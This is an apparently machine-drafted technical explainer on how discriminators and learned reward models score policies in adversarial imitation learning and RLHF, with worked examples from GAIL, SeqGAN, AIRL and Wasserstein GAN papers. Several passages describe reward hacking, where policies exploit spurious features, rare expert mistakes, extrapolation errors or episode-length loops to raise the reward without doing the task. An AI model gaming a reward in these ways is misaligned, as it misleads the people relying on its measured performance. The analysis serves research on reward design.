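# What a discriminator's reward encodes and how policies exploit it

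## Discriminators, reward models and the policies trained against them

A discriminator is a classifier that separates approved examples, such as expert behaviour or human writing, from the output of a model in training. Its score is usually an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that an item came from the approved set. Researchers first used discriminators to train image generators. Later they turned the score into a reward for simulated robots and text generators, because for many tasks nobody can write a formula for good work, and paying people to judge every attempt costs too much.

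In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to lift, stack and insert objects, using 100 human demonstrations for each task. A discriminator learned to tell single camera frames of the demonstrations from frames of the arm in training. The arm earned more reward the more its frames resembled those from the demonstrations, and the reward had no term for lifting or stacking.

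With the standard version of this method, an arm could learn to lift a block, but it failed once the researchers added irrelevant blocks to the table. In another experiment, the arm in the demonstrations had a gripper of a different colour, and lifting got worse even with a strengthened version of the method.

The arm was rewarded for frames that the classifier would classify as human. Lifting the block helps with that as long as the arm is clumsy and the human operators are not. Once the arm lifts well, lifting no longer separates the two sets, and the classifier has to use remaining differences, such as the gripper's colour or where the spare blocks lay in the demonstrations. These are spurious features, which separate the approved examples from the model's output but have no bearing on how well the model does the task. The arm can't change its gripper's colour, so the reward simply became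 uninformative. A model that does control a spurious feature can produce it and collect the reward. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to stand for.

### Policies, rewards and occupancy measures

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy, the model being trained, as a mapping from a state to a probability distribution over actions. For a robot arm, the state might be a camera frame and the action a motor command. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. After each action, the policy receives a number called a reward. Reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy by trial and error to increase its total reward.

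The total normally discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted in the same way. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

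ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and P(sₜ = s) is the probability that it is in state s at step t. Multiply each pair's reward by its occupancy, add everything up, and the result is the policy's expected total reward. Ho and Ermon also rely on an older result that every occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. "Behave like the expert" therefore becomes "match the expert's occupancy measure". That is a problem of making two distributions equal, and a discriminator is a tool for detecting that two distributions differ.

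### The two training loops

The original loop comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator network turns random noise into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of noise, turn it into images, and draw an equally large batch of real images.
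2. Label the real images 1 and the generated ones 0, and adjust the discriminator to lower its loss.
3. Draw fresh noise and adjust the generator so that the discriminator's score on its images rises.

The discriminator's loss in step 2 is the ordinary cross-entropy of a two-way classifier:

L(D) = −E[log D(x), x from the reference examples] − E[log(1 − D(x)), x from the generator]

E stands for an average. The reference examples are whatever the discriminator treats as positive, here the real images, and the negatives are the generated images. The loss rises when a reference example scores low (the left-hand term) or a negative scores high (the right-hand term). For a fixed generator, the score that minimises this loss depends only on the density ratio, which is how probable an image is among the reference examples divided by how probable it is among the negatives. Goodfellow and colleagues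 proved that with unlimited capacity the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. They also warned that a generator trained for too long without updating the discriminator can collapse onto a few images. A discriminator is called co-trained if it keeps training on the policy's new output and frozen if it stays fixed.

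Ho and Ermon carried the loop over to behaviour, and their method goes by the initials GAIL. Its reference examples are expert trajectories, records of states and actions that somebody collects once, before training:

1. Run the current policy in its environment and record the state-action pairs it produces.
2. Update the discriminator on expert pairs against policy pairs, with the same loss as above.
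3. Convert the discriminator's output into a reward and take one reinforcement-learning step to raise it.

Methods built on this pattern are called adversarial imitation. The original paper is easy to misread because Ho and Ermon's D is the probability that a pair came from the learner, while most current code uses the opposite convention, as Santana (2025) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. When D is the probability that the pair came from the expert, the GAIL reward is −log(1 − D), the same formula that Żołna and colleagues used for their robot arms.

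Santana illustrates a training round with invented scores. The expert's trajectory scores 0.9 and the policy's scores 0.3, which gives the policy a reward of 0.36 under the GAIL formula. The policy then changes its behaviour and scores 0.7, for a reward of 1.20. After the discriminator retrains, the same behaviour scores only 0.5, and its reward falls to 0.69. The reward for a given behaviour therefore depends on what the discriminator was most recently trained to tell apart.

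The method produces good imitators. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks where they knew the true objective and could measure success directly. On the hardest, making a three-dimensional humanoid run, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by plain supervised learning, never got past 60% of expert performance. Their demonstrations came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, though, rather than from people. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents and concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, with even the best reward formula differing between the two.

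### Why the score becomes a reward

An image generator can be trained against a discriminator without reinforcement learning because its output is a grid of continuous pixel values that depends smoothly on the network's weights. Backpropagation computes how each pixel should change to raise the discriminator's score, and then how the generator's weights should change to move the pixels in that direction.

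This chain breaks when the output is text. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *SeqGAN* that the discriminator's gradient indicates a slight change to the output, but the vocabulary probably contains no token that corresponds to a slightly changed word. They instead treated the text generator as a policy and used the discriminator's score on the finished sequence as its reward. To estimate how much credit a word in the middle deserves, they had the generator complete the sequence several times from that word onward and averaged the scores.

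In imitation learning, the discriminator's gradients can't pass directly back to the policy, because the policy samples its actions at random and the environment that produces the next state usually offers no gradients. The common solution is to make actions more probable when high scores follow them. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016) argue in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased but very noisy. They trained a differentiable model of the environment alongside the policy and sent the discriminator's gradients through it. On a simulated hopping robot with four demonstrations, their policy earned about 3,670 points against 3,614 for GAIL, a small gain in final performance. Most later work has kept the discriminator's score as a reward, which is convenient because reinforcement learning accepts a number from any source, but it means the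 policy learns about the task only through that number.

### Provenance labels and preference labels

Like a discriminator, a preference reward model is a network that can stand in for human judgment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a policy playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. The contractors picked the better clip, declared a tie, or declined to compare. The reward model learned to assign rewards that predicted these choices, using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy maximised the predicted reward while new comparisons kept arriving. Each judgment took three to five seconds, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

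Discriminators and preference models both take in behaviour and return a number, so a policy gets the same kind of signal from either. They are trained on different labels, though. A discriminator's labels record where each output came from, while a preference model's record which of two outputs a person liked better.

The labels in a discriminator's training data cannot record that the policy did well. If the robot arm performs a flawless lift, the lift is still labeled 0 because the arm produced it. A contractor comparing the same lift with a fumbled human demonstration could choose the arm's.

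Provenance labels require no human labelling, because the training program already records which outputs came from the policy. Preference labels take human time, but they cover tasks where people can recognise good performance without being able to demonstrate it, and they are based on people's judgments of the policy's own outputs.

Preference labels did not make the problem of exploitation go away. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward in this kind of training "at best a proxy objective" and says it needs regularisation, some restraint on how hard the policy pursues it. For language models the usual restraint is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty charges the policy for moving away from a fixed starting model:

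maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, r is the learned reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. (GAIL also uses KL divergence, but only to limit each update, so the policy can move any distance over many updates.) Without the penalty, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model, which is the usual reason for including it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains more specifically that the comparisons used to train the reward model come from the starting model's own responses, so a policy that stays close to the starting model stays where the reward model has data.

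Some training uses neither a KL penalty nor a learned reward. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training language models to reason at length, drops the KL term because such models move far from their starting point anyway. It replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that returns 1 if the answer matches the known solution and −1 otherwise, on the grounds that reward models usually suffer from reward hacking. This works for mathematics and code, but not for tasks without an answer key, which are the tasks people typically use discriminators and preference models for.

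### Three tests for a learned reward

To replace the people it stands in for, a learned reward would have to be a value specification, meaning that it ranks outcomes as those people would. The ranking has to hold for outcomes nobody has seen yet, while a policy is optimising the reward, and after the environment has changed. A reward can pass or fail each of these three tests separately.

The easiest test to run is whether the reward ranks familiar outcomes correctly. People rank outcomes like those in the training data, and their ranking is compared with the reward's. For the robot arm, these outcomes would be successful and failed lifts, all with the same gripper on the same table. The discriminator's accuracy can't replace this test, because it measures how well the network identifies where a frame came from. A discriminator that relied on the gripper's colour alone could classify every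 frame correctly and still give a lift and a drop the same score.

A reward's ranking of outcomes may not stay correct when a policy optimises it. The policy moves towards whatever scores high, which can take it off-distribution, to outcomes that are rare or absent in the reward's training data. The training loss does not constrain the reward there. Goodfellow and colleagues note in a proof that their discriminator need not be defined outside the support of the two distributions, meaning the outcomes to which either gives non-zero probability. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Co-training a discriminator similarly adds new data as the policy changes, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. These methods keep the policy close to the reward's training data, but they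 do not make the reward correct far from it.

A reward learned from an expert may not stay correct when the environment changes. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes learning how an expert acts from inferring why. Copying the expert's actions can fail when the task or the physics changes, while a reward that captures the expert's reasons could be used to train a new policy under the new conditions. Such a reward is hard to learn partly because a reward can contain terms that leave the best policy unchanged in the training environment but alter it in another. Adding such terms is called reward shaping.

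Ho and Ermon did not design GAIL for this last use. They asked why one should learn an objective at all if the goal is a policy that imitates, and they described the discriminator as "a local cost function" that supplies a learning signal. A GAIL run can therefore succeed completely and still produce a useless reward. At the theoretical end point, the policy matches the expert, the discriminator outputs ½ for everything either of them does, and the reward is 0.69 for every action in every state they visit.

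## What a discriminator's score measures

A discriminator learns only from labels that record where each outcome came from. That fixes what its score means, at least for a discriminator that has learned everything the labels can teach. Write p(x) for the probability of an outcome x among the reference examples and q(x) for its probability under the policy. The outcome can be an image, a state-action pair or a complete response. With equal numbers of reference examples and policy outputs in each batch, x contributes this much to the discriminator's loss:

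−p(x) · log D(x) − q(x) · log(1 − D(x))

Here log is the natural logarithm. Now suppose D can take any value at x without affecting its values elsewhere. The best score for x is then simply the one that makes this expression smallest. The slope of the expression is −p(x)/D(x) + q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is zero when

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for image generators, and the argument works for any two distributions. Dividing D by 1 − D leaves the density ratio p(x)/q(x). The logarithm of that ratio is the logit, the number a classifier network computes just before it squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1:

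log( D(x) / (1 − D(x)) ) = log( p(x) / q(x) )

A score of 0.9 for an output x means that x is nine times as probable among the reference examples as under the policy. A score of 0.5 means the two probabilities are equal. If the batches hold twice as many reference examples as policy outputs, every logit rises by log 2, about 0.69, and the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the optimal discriminator as a "local" density ratio, because its score at x depends only on the probabilities of x under the reference and the policy. An outcome that makes up half of the reference examples and a quarter of the policy's output scores 2/3, and so does one that appears once in a million reference examples and once in two million policy outputs. Neither probability measures quality, so a high score means only that the policy produces the outcome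 less often than it appears in the reference.

### Actions and states

In imitation learning an outcome is a state together with an action, and the ratio splits into two parts. Baram and colleagues derived the split with Bayes' rule. They use the same reversed convention for D as Ho and Ermon, so their formula looks inverted next to this one:

log( p(s, a) / q(s, a) ) = log( expert's π(a | s) / policy's π(a | s) ) + log( expert's P(s) / policy's P(s) )

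The first term compares how often the two choose this action once they are in the state, and the second compares how often they reach the state.

Suppose a driving policy drifts onto the hard shoulder ten times as often as the expert, and once there steers back exactly as the expert would. The action ratio is 1 and the state ratio is 1/10, so the logit is −2.30 and the score is 0.09. The recovery is good, but it scores low because of the state it happened in. Conversely, an action that the policy overuses can score high. If the policy takes an action twice as often as the expert would, in a state that the expert visits ten times as often as the policy, the combined ratio is 5 and the score is 0.83.

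Reinforcement learning makes this less of a defect because it adds up rewards over time, so the low scores on the hard shoulder count against the earlier steering that led there. Baram and colleagues conclude that a policy has to account for how its actions change the states it will reach, as well as for the actions themselves. But a single score doesn't measure the action alone. Comparing two actions in the same state does isolate the action, because the state ratio cancels.

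Language models that answer a shared set of prompts avoid the problem, since both sides face the same prompts equally often. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained small "student" models to imitate a larger "teacher", GPT-5 Chat, from the text of its responses alone. Their discriminator uses the Bradley-Terry formula from preference learning. It receives a teacher response and a student response to the same prompt, and training widens the gap between their scores. They proved that the best possible score for a response y to a prompt x is

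r(x, y) = log( teacher's probability of y / negatives' probability of y ) + c(x)

The proof assumes that both sources give every response some probability. Given one response from each source in unknown order, the odds that the first came from the teacher are its density ratio divided by the second's. The Bradley-Terry formula sets the log of those odds equal to the difference between the two scores, which gives the result.

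Because the loss contains only differences between scores, it does not determine the constant c(x), which can vary from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily more teacher-like than a response that scores 1 on another. This did no harm in training, which used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards each response relative to the average for its own prompt. It would matter if someone filtered responses by applying a single threshold to the raw score.

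In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher answers in style A 80% of the time and in style B 20% of the time, while the student does the opposite. A's score is then higher than B's by log 16, or about 2.77. The denominator is the distribution of the responses used as negatives, so adding older student responses to the negatives also changes the reward.

### An expert who errs more often than the policy

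In that example, the ratio favours A because the student produces it less often than the teacher does. The ratio doesn't measure whether A is good. This hardly matters when the teacher is better than the student, but suppose an expert makes a certain mistake in 1% of attempts and the policy makes it in only 0.1%.

| Outcome | Expert | Policy | Density ratio | Logit | Score D | GAIL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
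| Mistake | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.91 | 2.40 |
| Correct act | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The mistake earns more than three times the reward of the correct act, so following the reward makes the policy worse at the task whether or not the discriminator keeps retraining. If the discriminator stayed fixed, a policy that optimised its score would make the mistake every time. If it keeps retraining, the ratio shrinks as the mistakes return, and the incentive to make them disappears once the policy errs as often as the expert does.

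The score fails the easiest test of a value specification, ranking familiar outcomes as people would, even though the discriminator is optimal, has unlimited data, and both outcomes are familiar to the expert and the policy. The same arithmetic rewards good behaviour that the policy neglects. If the expert double-checks a measurement in 1% of attempts and the policy in 0.1%, the double-check also has a logit of 2.30.

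Imitation works well in practice because policies usually start much worse than their experts. When a policy errs half the time, the discriminator gives the mistake a logit of −3.91 and the correct act a logit of 0.68, so it ranks them correctly. The order reverses when the policy's error rate falls below the expert's.

A real discriminator may well miss a difference this rare. One that outputs ½ for everything has a loss of 1.386, and recognising the mistake perfectly would lower the loss only to 1.382. Whether a network learns to make this 0.3% improvement depends on its size, how long it trains and how easy the mistake is to recognise. Among rare mistakes, a conspicuous one is more likely to be rewarded in this way than a subtle one.

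### Outcomes missing from both sides

The formula also applies only to outcomes that at least one side produces. For example, a task might have four possible outcomes: two good answers, a bad answer that the policy often gives, and a fourth that neither side has produced.

| Outcome | Reference p | Policy q | Score D | Score once q equals p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good answer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
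| Second good answer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Bad answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | undefined |
| Never produced | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The formula gives 0/0 for the fourth outcome. That outcome adds nothing to the loss at any score, so training doesn't push the score up or down.

The third row is more troublesome. At first the bad answer correctly scores 0, and the policy learns to avoid it. Once the policy stops giving that answer, new batches no longer contain it, so nothing in the loss keeps its score at 0. The network's weights may preserve the low score for a while, but later updates can change it without increasing the discriminator's loss.

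In theory, a language model's ratio rarely has this problem, because the model usually gives every possible text a nonzero probability. In practice, a batch of a few hundred responses will contain none of the texts that have a one-in-a-trillion chance, so the discriminator's scores for those texts are as unconstrained as if the ratio did not exist.

A network still outputs a score for outcomes outside the range of its training data, and that score depends on how the network extrapolates. Suppose that reference answers run from 100 to 300 words and the policy's answers from 50 to 250. A discriminator that is linear in length learns that longer answers are more reference-like, so it gives a 1,000-word answer a score near 1. A decision tree trained on the same answers would give the 1,000-word answer the same score as a 300-word one. Both can fit the training data reasonably well, but they score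 the 1,000-word answer differently because the data contains no answers near that length.

Regularisation, which restricts a network so that it doesn't fit its data too closely, has a similar influence. In *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) repeatedly trained a small discriminator on samples from two bell-shaped distributions, using different gradient penalties. These are extra loss terms that control how steeply the score changes as the input changes. One version pulls the slope towards 1 and another pulls it towards 0. The resulting maps of the score across the plane looked different, although the task was the same. Adding such a penalty to stabilise training therefore also affects, usually unintentionally, what reward the policy will find in unfamiliar situations.

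### A policy that matches the reference exactly

Once q(x) equals p(x), the ratio is 1 for every outcome that the expert and the policy produce, so a fully successful GAIL run ends with a constant score of ½. A second policy trained from scratch on this discriminator would receive the same reward for every action within the expert's range and an arbitrary reward for actions outside it.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for this reason call GAIL's discriminator "unsuitable as a reward". (The method they propose instead, AIRL, builds the discriminator from parts so that a separate reward can be taken out of it.)

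Training never quite reaches an exact match, so a real discriminator still holds some information at the end, but only about what separates the expert from the version of the policy it last trained against. If a driving policy has matched the expert's steering but still brakes too late, the remaining score is about braking. A new policy trained on that score could drive off the road without losing much reward, because steering no longer distinguished the expert from the old policy when the discriminator last trained.

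The discriminator's loss ought to show how close the policy has come. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the loss of an optimal discriminator is

2 log 2 − 2 · JSD(p, q)

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2 when they have no outcome in common, so the loss is 1.386 in the first case and 0 in the second.

With finite data, this measure can fail completely. Thanh-Tung and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, two samples of continuous data, such as images with real-valued pixels, share no items, even when they come from the same distribution. A large enough network can therefore memorise which sample each item belongs to and score every reference example 1 and every policy output 0, however good the policy is. They showed that ordinary training pushes the network towards this memorised solution and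 away from p/(p + q). In their two-distribution experiment, enlarging the sample did not fix the problem.

A discriminator is less able to separate short discrete outputs by memorising them, because the same output can appear in both the reference data and the policy's samples. This limit doesn't apply to long responses or camera frames. In imitation learning, the reference data is especially easy to memorise because it is often a small, fixed set of demonstrations that the network is trained on repeatedly.

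Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that a discriminator estimates a ratio by supervised learning and is "subject to the failures of supervised learning", overfitting and underfitting. The usual precaution against overfitting is to update the discriminator only once or a few times per round, which keeps it from reaching its optimum on the sample. In practice, a policy's score therefore comes from a partly trained classifier, and the timing of the updates limits how well the score approximates the density ratio.

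### Distributions that barely overlap

A discriminator can reach perfect accuracy by memorising limited data, but it can also do so without memorising if the two distributions barely overlap. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) showed that the distributions of real and generated images usually barely overlap.

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can vary its output in at most 100 independent ways, so its images form a thin sheet in a space of 12,288 dimensions. There is good evidence that real images also lie on a thin sheet. Two such sheets almost never coincide over any stretch, just as two random curves in a room cross at most at isolated points. Any overlap therefore has probability zero, and some discriminator can separate real images from generated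 ones perfectly.

That discriminator outputs 1 on and around the real images and 0 on and around the generated ones. The score is flat in both places, so the generator has no slope to learn from. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that as a discriminator approaches this perfect one, the gradient that reaches the generator shrinks to zero. They also proved that the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of log 2 however close together the sheets lie, so it can be the same for a generator whose images are off by an invisible amount as for one that produces noise.

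They tested this on DCGAN, a standard image generator of the time. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the training data), froze it, and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose images were already very good. Within 4,000 steps, the gradient available to the generator had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

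A common remedy is to train the generator to minimise −log D instead of log(1 − D), which gives a strong gradient even when the discriminator is confident. In the same experiments, this gradient grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, and the updates made the images visibly worse. Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that the gradient can have infinite variance, but their proof treats the errors in the discriminator's score and in its slope as independent random noise. They admit this assumption is too strong, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

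Policies trained by reinforcement learning don't use the slope of the score, but a confident discriminator hampers their training too. If every output scores almost exactly 0, the GAIL reward is also almost exactly 0, so good and bad attempts get nearly the same reward. A method like GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, would enlarge the tiny differences that remain, even if they were unrelated to the task. With the robot arm, the wrong-coloured gripper meant that no frame from one set could appear in the other, so the two supports were disjoint however well the arm lifted.

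Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs. Noise thickens both sheets until they overlap, which makes the ratio well defined and smooth. But if the discriminator trains on noisy images and the generator then optimises the score of its clean ones, the clean images lie in a region that the noisy training data hits with probability zero. The discriminator's errors in that region don't affect its training loss, and the generator optimises only there. Arjovsky and Bottou warn that the generator would reach a low loss while producing meaningless images, and they recommend adding noise to the generator's images before scoring them as well. With any learned reward, outputs should go through the same processing as the discriminator's training data before they are scored.

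### Discriminators that are too small

The discriminators discussed so far have been too good, but a discriminator of limited size can miss differences between distributions. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) asked how different two distributions could be while every network with n adjustable parameters gave them nearly the same average score.

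A generator's distribution can be very different from the reference distribution even when no discriminator with n parameters can tell them apart to within ε. This can happen when the generator produces only a fixed random sample of roughly n/ε² outcomes from the reference distribution, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A network with n parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different scoring functions, and a large enough sample has nearly the right average under all of them at once. Giving the discriminator more reference examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from the number of parameters.

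The bound may be too large to explain why a model repeats itself. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, n/ε² is 100 million outcomes, though that is a tiny fraction of all possible images. The theorem shows that this many outcomes are enough to fool every network of that size, but a particular network may be fooled by far fewer. Thanh-Tung and colleagues cite later experiments that estimated the variety of trained generators by looking for near-duplicates in random batches. The generators produced several times as many distinct images as there were training examples.

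Severe collapse, where a generator produces only a few kinds of image, probably has other causes. Goodfellow's tutorial attributes it to a defect in the training procedure, because generators trained to minimise other divergences also collapse. Thanh-Tung and colleagues attribute it to overfitted discriminators, whose score can rise so steeply near one reference example that it pulls many of the generator's outputs towards that example. If they are right, a larger discriminator would remove the blind spot that Arora and colleagues identified but make collapse more likely through overfitting.

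Either way, an average score close to ½ is ambiguous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, for restricted discriminators in general, the measured distance can be small because the distributions are close or because the chosen networks are "too weak to see the difference". When the score is used as a reward, a policy can therefore score as well as a successful one while no longer being pushed to vary its answers or fix a subtle fault.

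### The Wasserstein critic

The trouble with barely overlapping distributions arises because a density ratio treats two outcomes as either the same or different, no matter how close they are. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposed a score based on distance instead.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. "Wasserstein GAN" illustrates this with two parallel vertical lines a distance θ apart, with the reference distribution spread evenly along one and the generator's output along the other. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 whenever the lines are apart and 0 when they coincide.

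Nobody can search through all transport plans for images, but the distance has a second definition that a network can approximate:

W(p, q) = max over f of ( E[f(x), x from the reference examples] − E[f(x), x from the policy] )

The function f, called the critic, can be any 1-Lipschitz function, meaning that its values at two inputs differ by at most the distance between those inputs. As with a discriminator, training raises the critic's average score on reference examples and lowers it on the policy's output, but the objective has no logarithms and the score isn't limited to between 0 and 1.

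A critic's score is therefore a real number with no fixed zero, not a probability or a log ratio. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so only differences between scores are meaningful. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) shows that the optimal critic's score rises by one unit per unit of distance along the straight line from a generated item to the reference item that the optimal transport plan pairs it with. The difference between the two items' scores is thus the distance between them.

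Suppose all the reference examples sit at 0 on a number line and the policy always outputs 3. The critic f(x) = −x is optimal. It gives the reference 0 and the policy −3, and a policy that moves to 2 gains one point. A perfect discriminator could give the reference a score of 1 and give both 2 and 3 a score of 0, so moving from 3 to 2 would gain the policy nothing. The critic's advantage is that researchers can train it to convergence and it will still reward the policy for moving closer to the reference. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that, on images of bedrooms, the critic's loss tracked how good the generated images looked, which makes the loss useful for monitoring training.

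The critic's score is not meaningful everywhere. In the number-line example, f(x) = −|x| and f(x) = −x are both optimal, because each separates 0 from 3 by three points. But they disagree about an output of −5. The first gives it −5, while the second gives it +5, which is higher than the reference's score. A policy trained on the second critic would be rewarded for overshooting. The critic also behaves worse than a discriminator when p and q are equal. The two averages in the formula then cancel for any f, so every allowed function is optimal and the score need not settle to a constant.

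The critic doesn't solve the problem of a fallible expert either. If the policy errs less often than the expert, the optimal critic still scores the mistake above the correct action. The size of the gap now depends on how far apart the two outcomes are, rather than on the ratio of the expert's error rate to the policy's.

The exact reading also requires an optimal critic, which nobody has in practice. Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's slope by clipping the network's weights to a small range, a method they called "clearly terrible", and *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* replaced clipping with a penalty that pulls the slope towards 1. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) examined critics trained with such a penalty and concluded that their loss does not meaningfully approximate the distance.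 Methods that estimated the distance between batches more accurately produced worse images.

They argue that the true distance would be a poor objective for images because it compares them pixel by pixel. In their experiments, a batch of real photographs was further from the data set, on average, than a batch of blurry composites at the centres of clusters. They attribute the success of these models to the limit on the critic's slope, which also helps ordinary discriminators.

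Limiting the critic's slope causes a problem when the score is a reward, because the limit depends on the distance between the critic's inputs. A camera frame of a gripper holding a block and a frame of a gripper that has just missed it may differ in only a few dozen pixels, so the critic can give them only slightly different scores. A change in lighting alters every pixel, so the same limit allows a much larger difference in reward.

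## Turning the score into a reward

Any increasing function of the density ratio ranks outcomes in the same order. But reinforcement learning adds up rewards over an episode, and the sum also depends on their size and sign. The designer therefore has to choose a formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward for each step. The table shows four common choices, where ℓ is the logit log(p/q) and m is an equal mixture of the reference distribution p and the policy's distribution q.

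| Reward | In terms of ℓ | Range | Value at D = ½ | Divergence it minimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 0 to ∞ | 0.69 | 2 · JSD(p, q) |
| log D | −log(1 + e^−ℓ) | −∞ to 0 | −0.69 | KL(q ‖ p) − 2 · JSD(p, q) |
| log D − log(1 − D) | ℓ | −∞ to ∞ | 0 | KL(q ‖ p) |
| D | 1 / (1 + e^−ℓ) | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | KL(p ‖ m) |

GAIL uses −log(1 − D) as the reward, AIRL uses the logit, and a method called VARL uses D itself. The formula given for a method can vary between papers. For example, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) presents GAIL with log D.

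### The divergence behind each formula

The last column holds if the discriminator is optimal and is retrained after every small change to the policy. Each policy update is then a descent step on the listed divergence. This is easiest to see for the logit, because the average of log(p/q) over the policy's behaviour is −KL(q ‖ p). The entry for log D follows from the rows on either side of it, since log D equals the logit minus the GAIL reward.

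The reverse KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is infinite if the policy does anything the expert never does, but the penalty for leaving out some of the expert's behaviours is limited. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that imitation usually needs this property. If experts pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the policy only has to copy one of these, but GAIL and behavioural cloning often blend the two.

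Ghasemipour and colleagues tested the opposite direction, KL(p ‖ q), which penalises a policy for leaving out anything the expert does. Their reward, FAIRL, is −ℓ · e^ℓ. Oddly, it peaks at 0.37, where the expert is about a third as likely as the policy to take a step. A step earns −23 if the expert takes it ten times as often as the policy does. They interpret this as making the policy spread over the expert's behaviour from the outside inwards.

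On four simulated robots, FAIRL and AIRL performed about equally well. With four demonstrations, a four-legged robot scored 6,607 under FAIRL, 6,024 under AIRL and 82 under behavioural cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that adversarial methods gain mainly from matching the states an expert visits, and that they could not tell from their experiments which direction of KL is better.

All of these results assume that the policy can't affect how long an episode lasts. If every episode lasts T steps, the total reward is T times the average reward per step, so the policy can raise the total only by raising the average. Ghasemipour and colleagues derive this for episodes of equal length, or for episodes that end with a fixed probability at each step. A policy that can end an episode, or avoid ending it, can also raise the total by changing the episode's length.

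### Survival bias and termination bias

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the problem with three states: A, B and a goal that ends the episode. The possible moves are A→B, B→A and B→goal. The expert takes A→B→goal, and the policy loops back once, taking A→B→A→B→goal.

Train a discriminator on these two paths and convert its output with −log(1 − D):

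- A→B makes up half of the steps on both paths, so D = 1/2 and the reward is 0.69.
- B→goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the policy's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.10.
- The expert never moves from B to A, so D = 0 and the reward is 0.

With a discount of 0.99, the totals are:

expert's path: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

looping path: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

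The discriminator identifies the backward step perfectly and gives it the lowest possible reward, but the loop still pays more. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because they use base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

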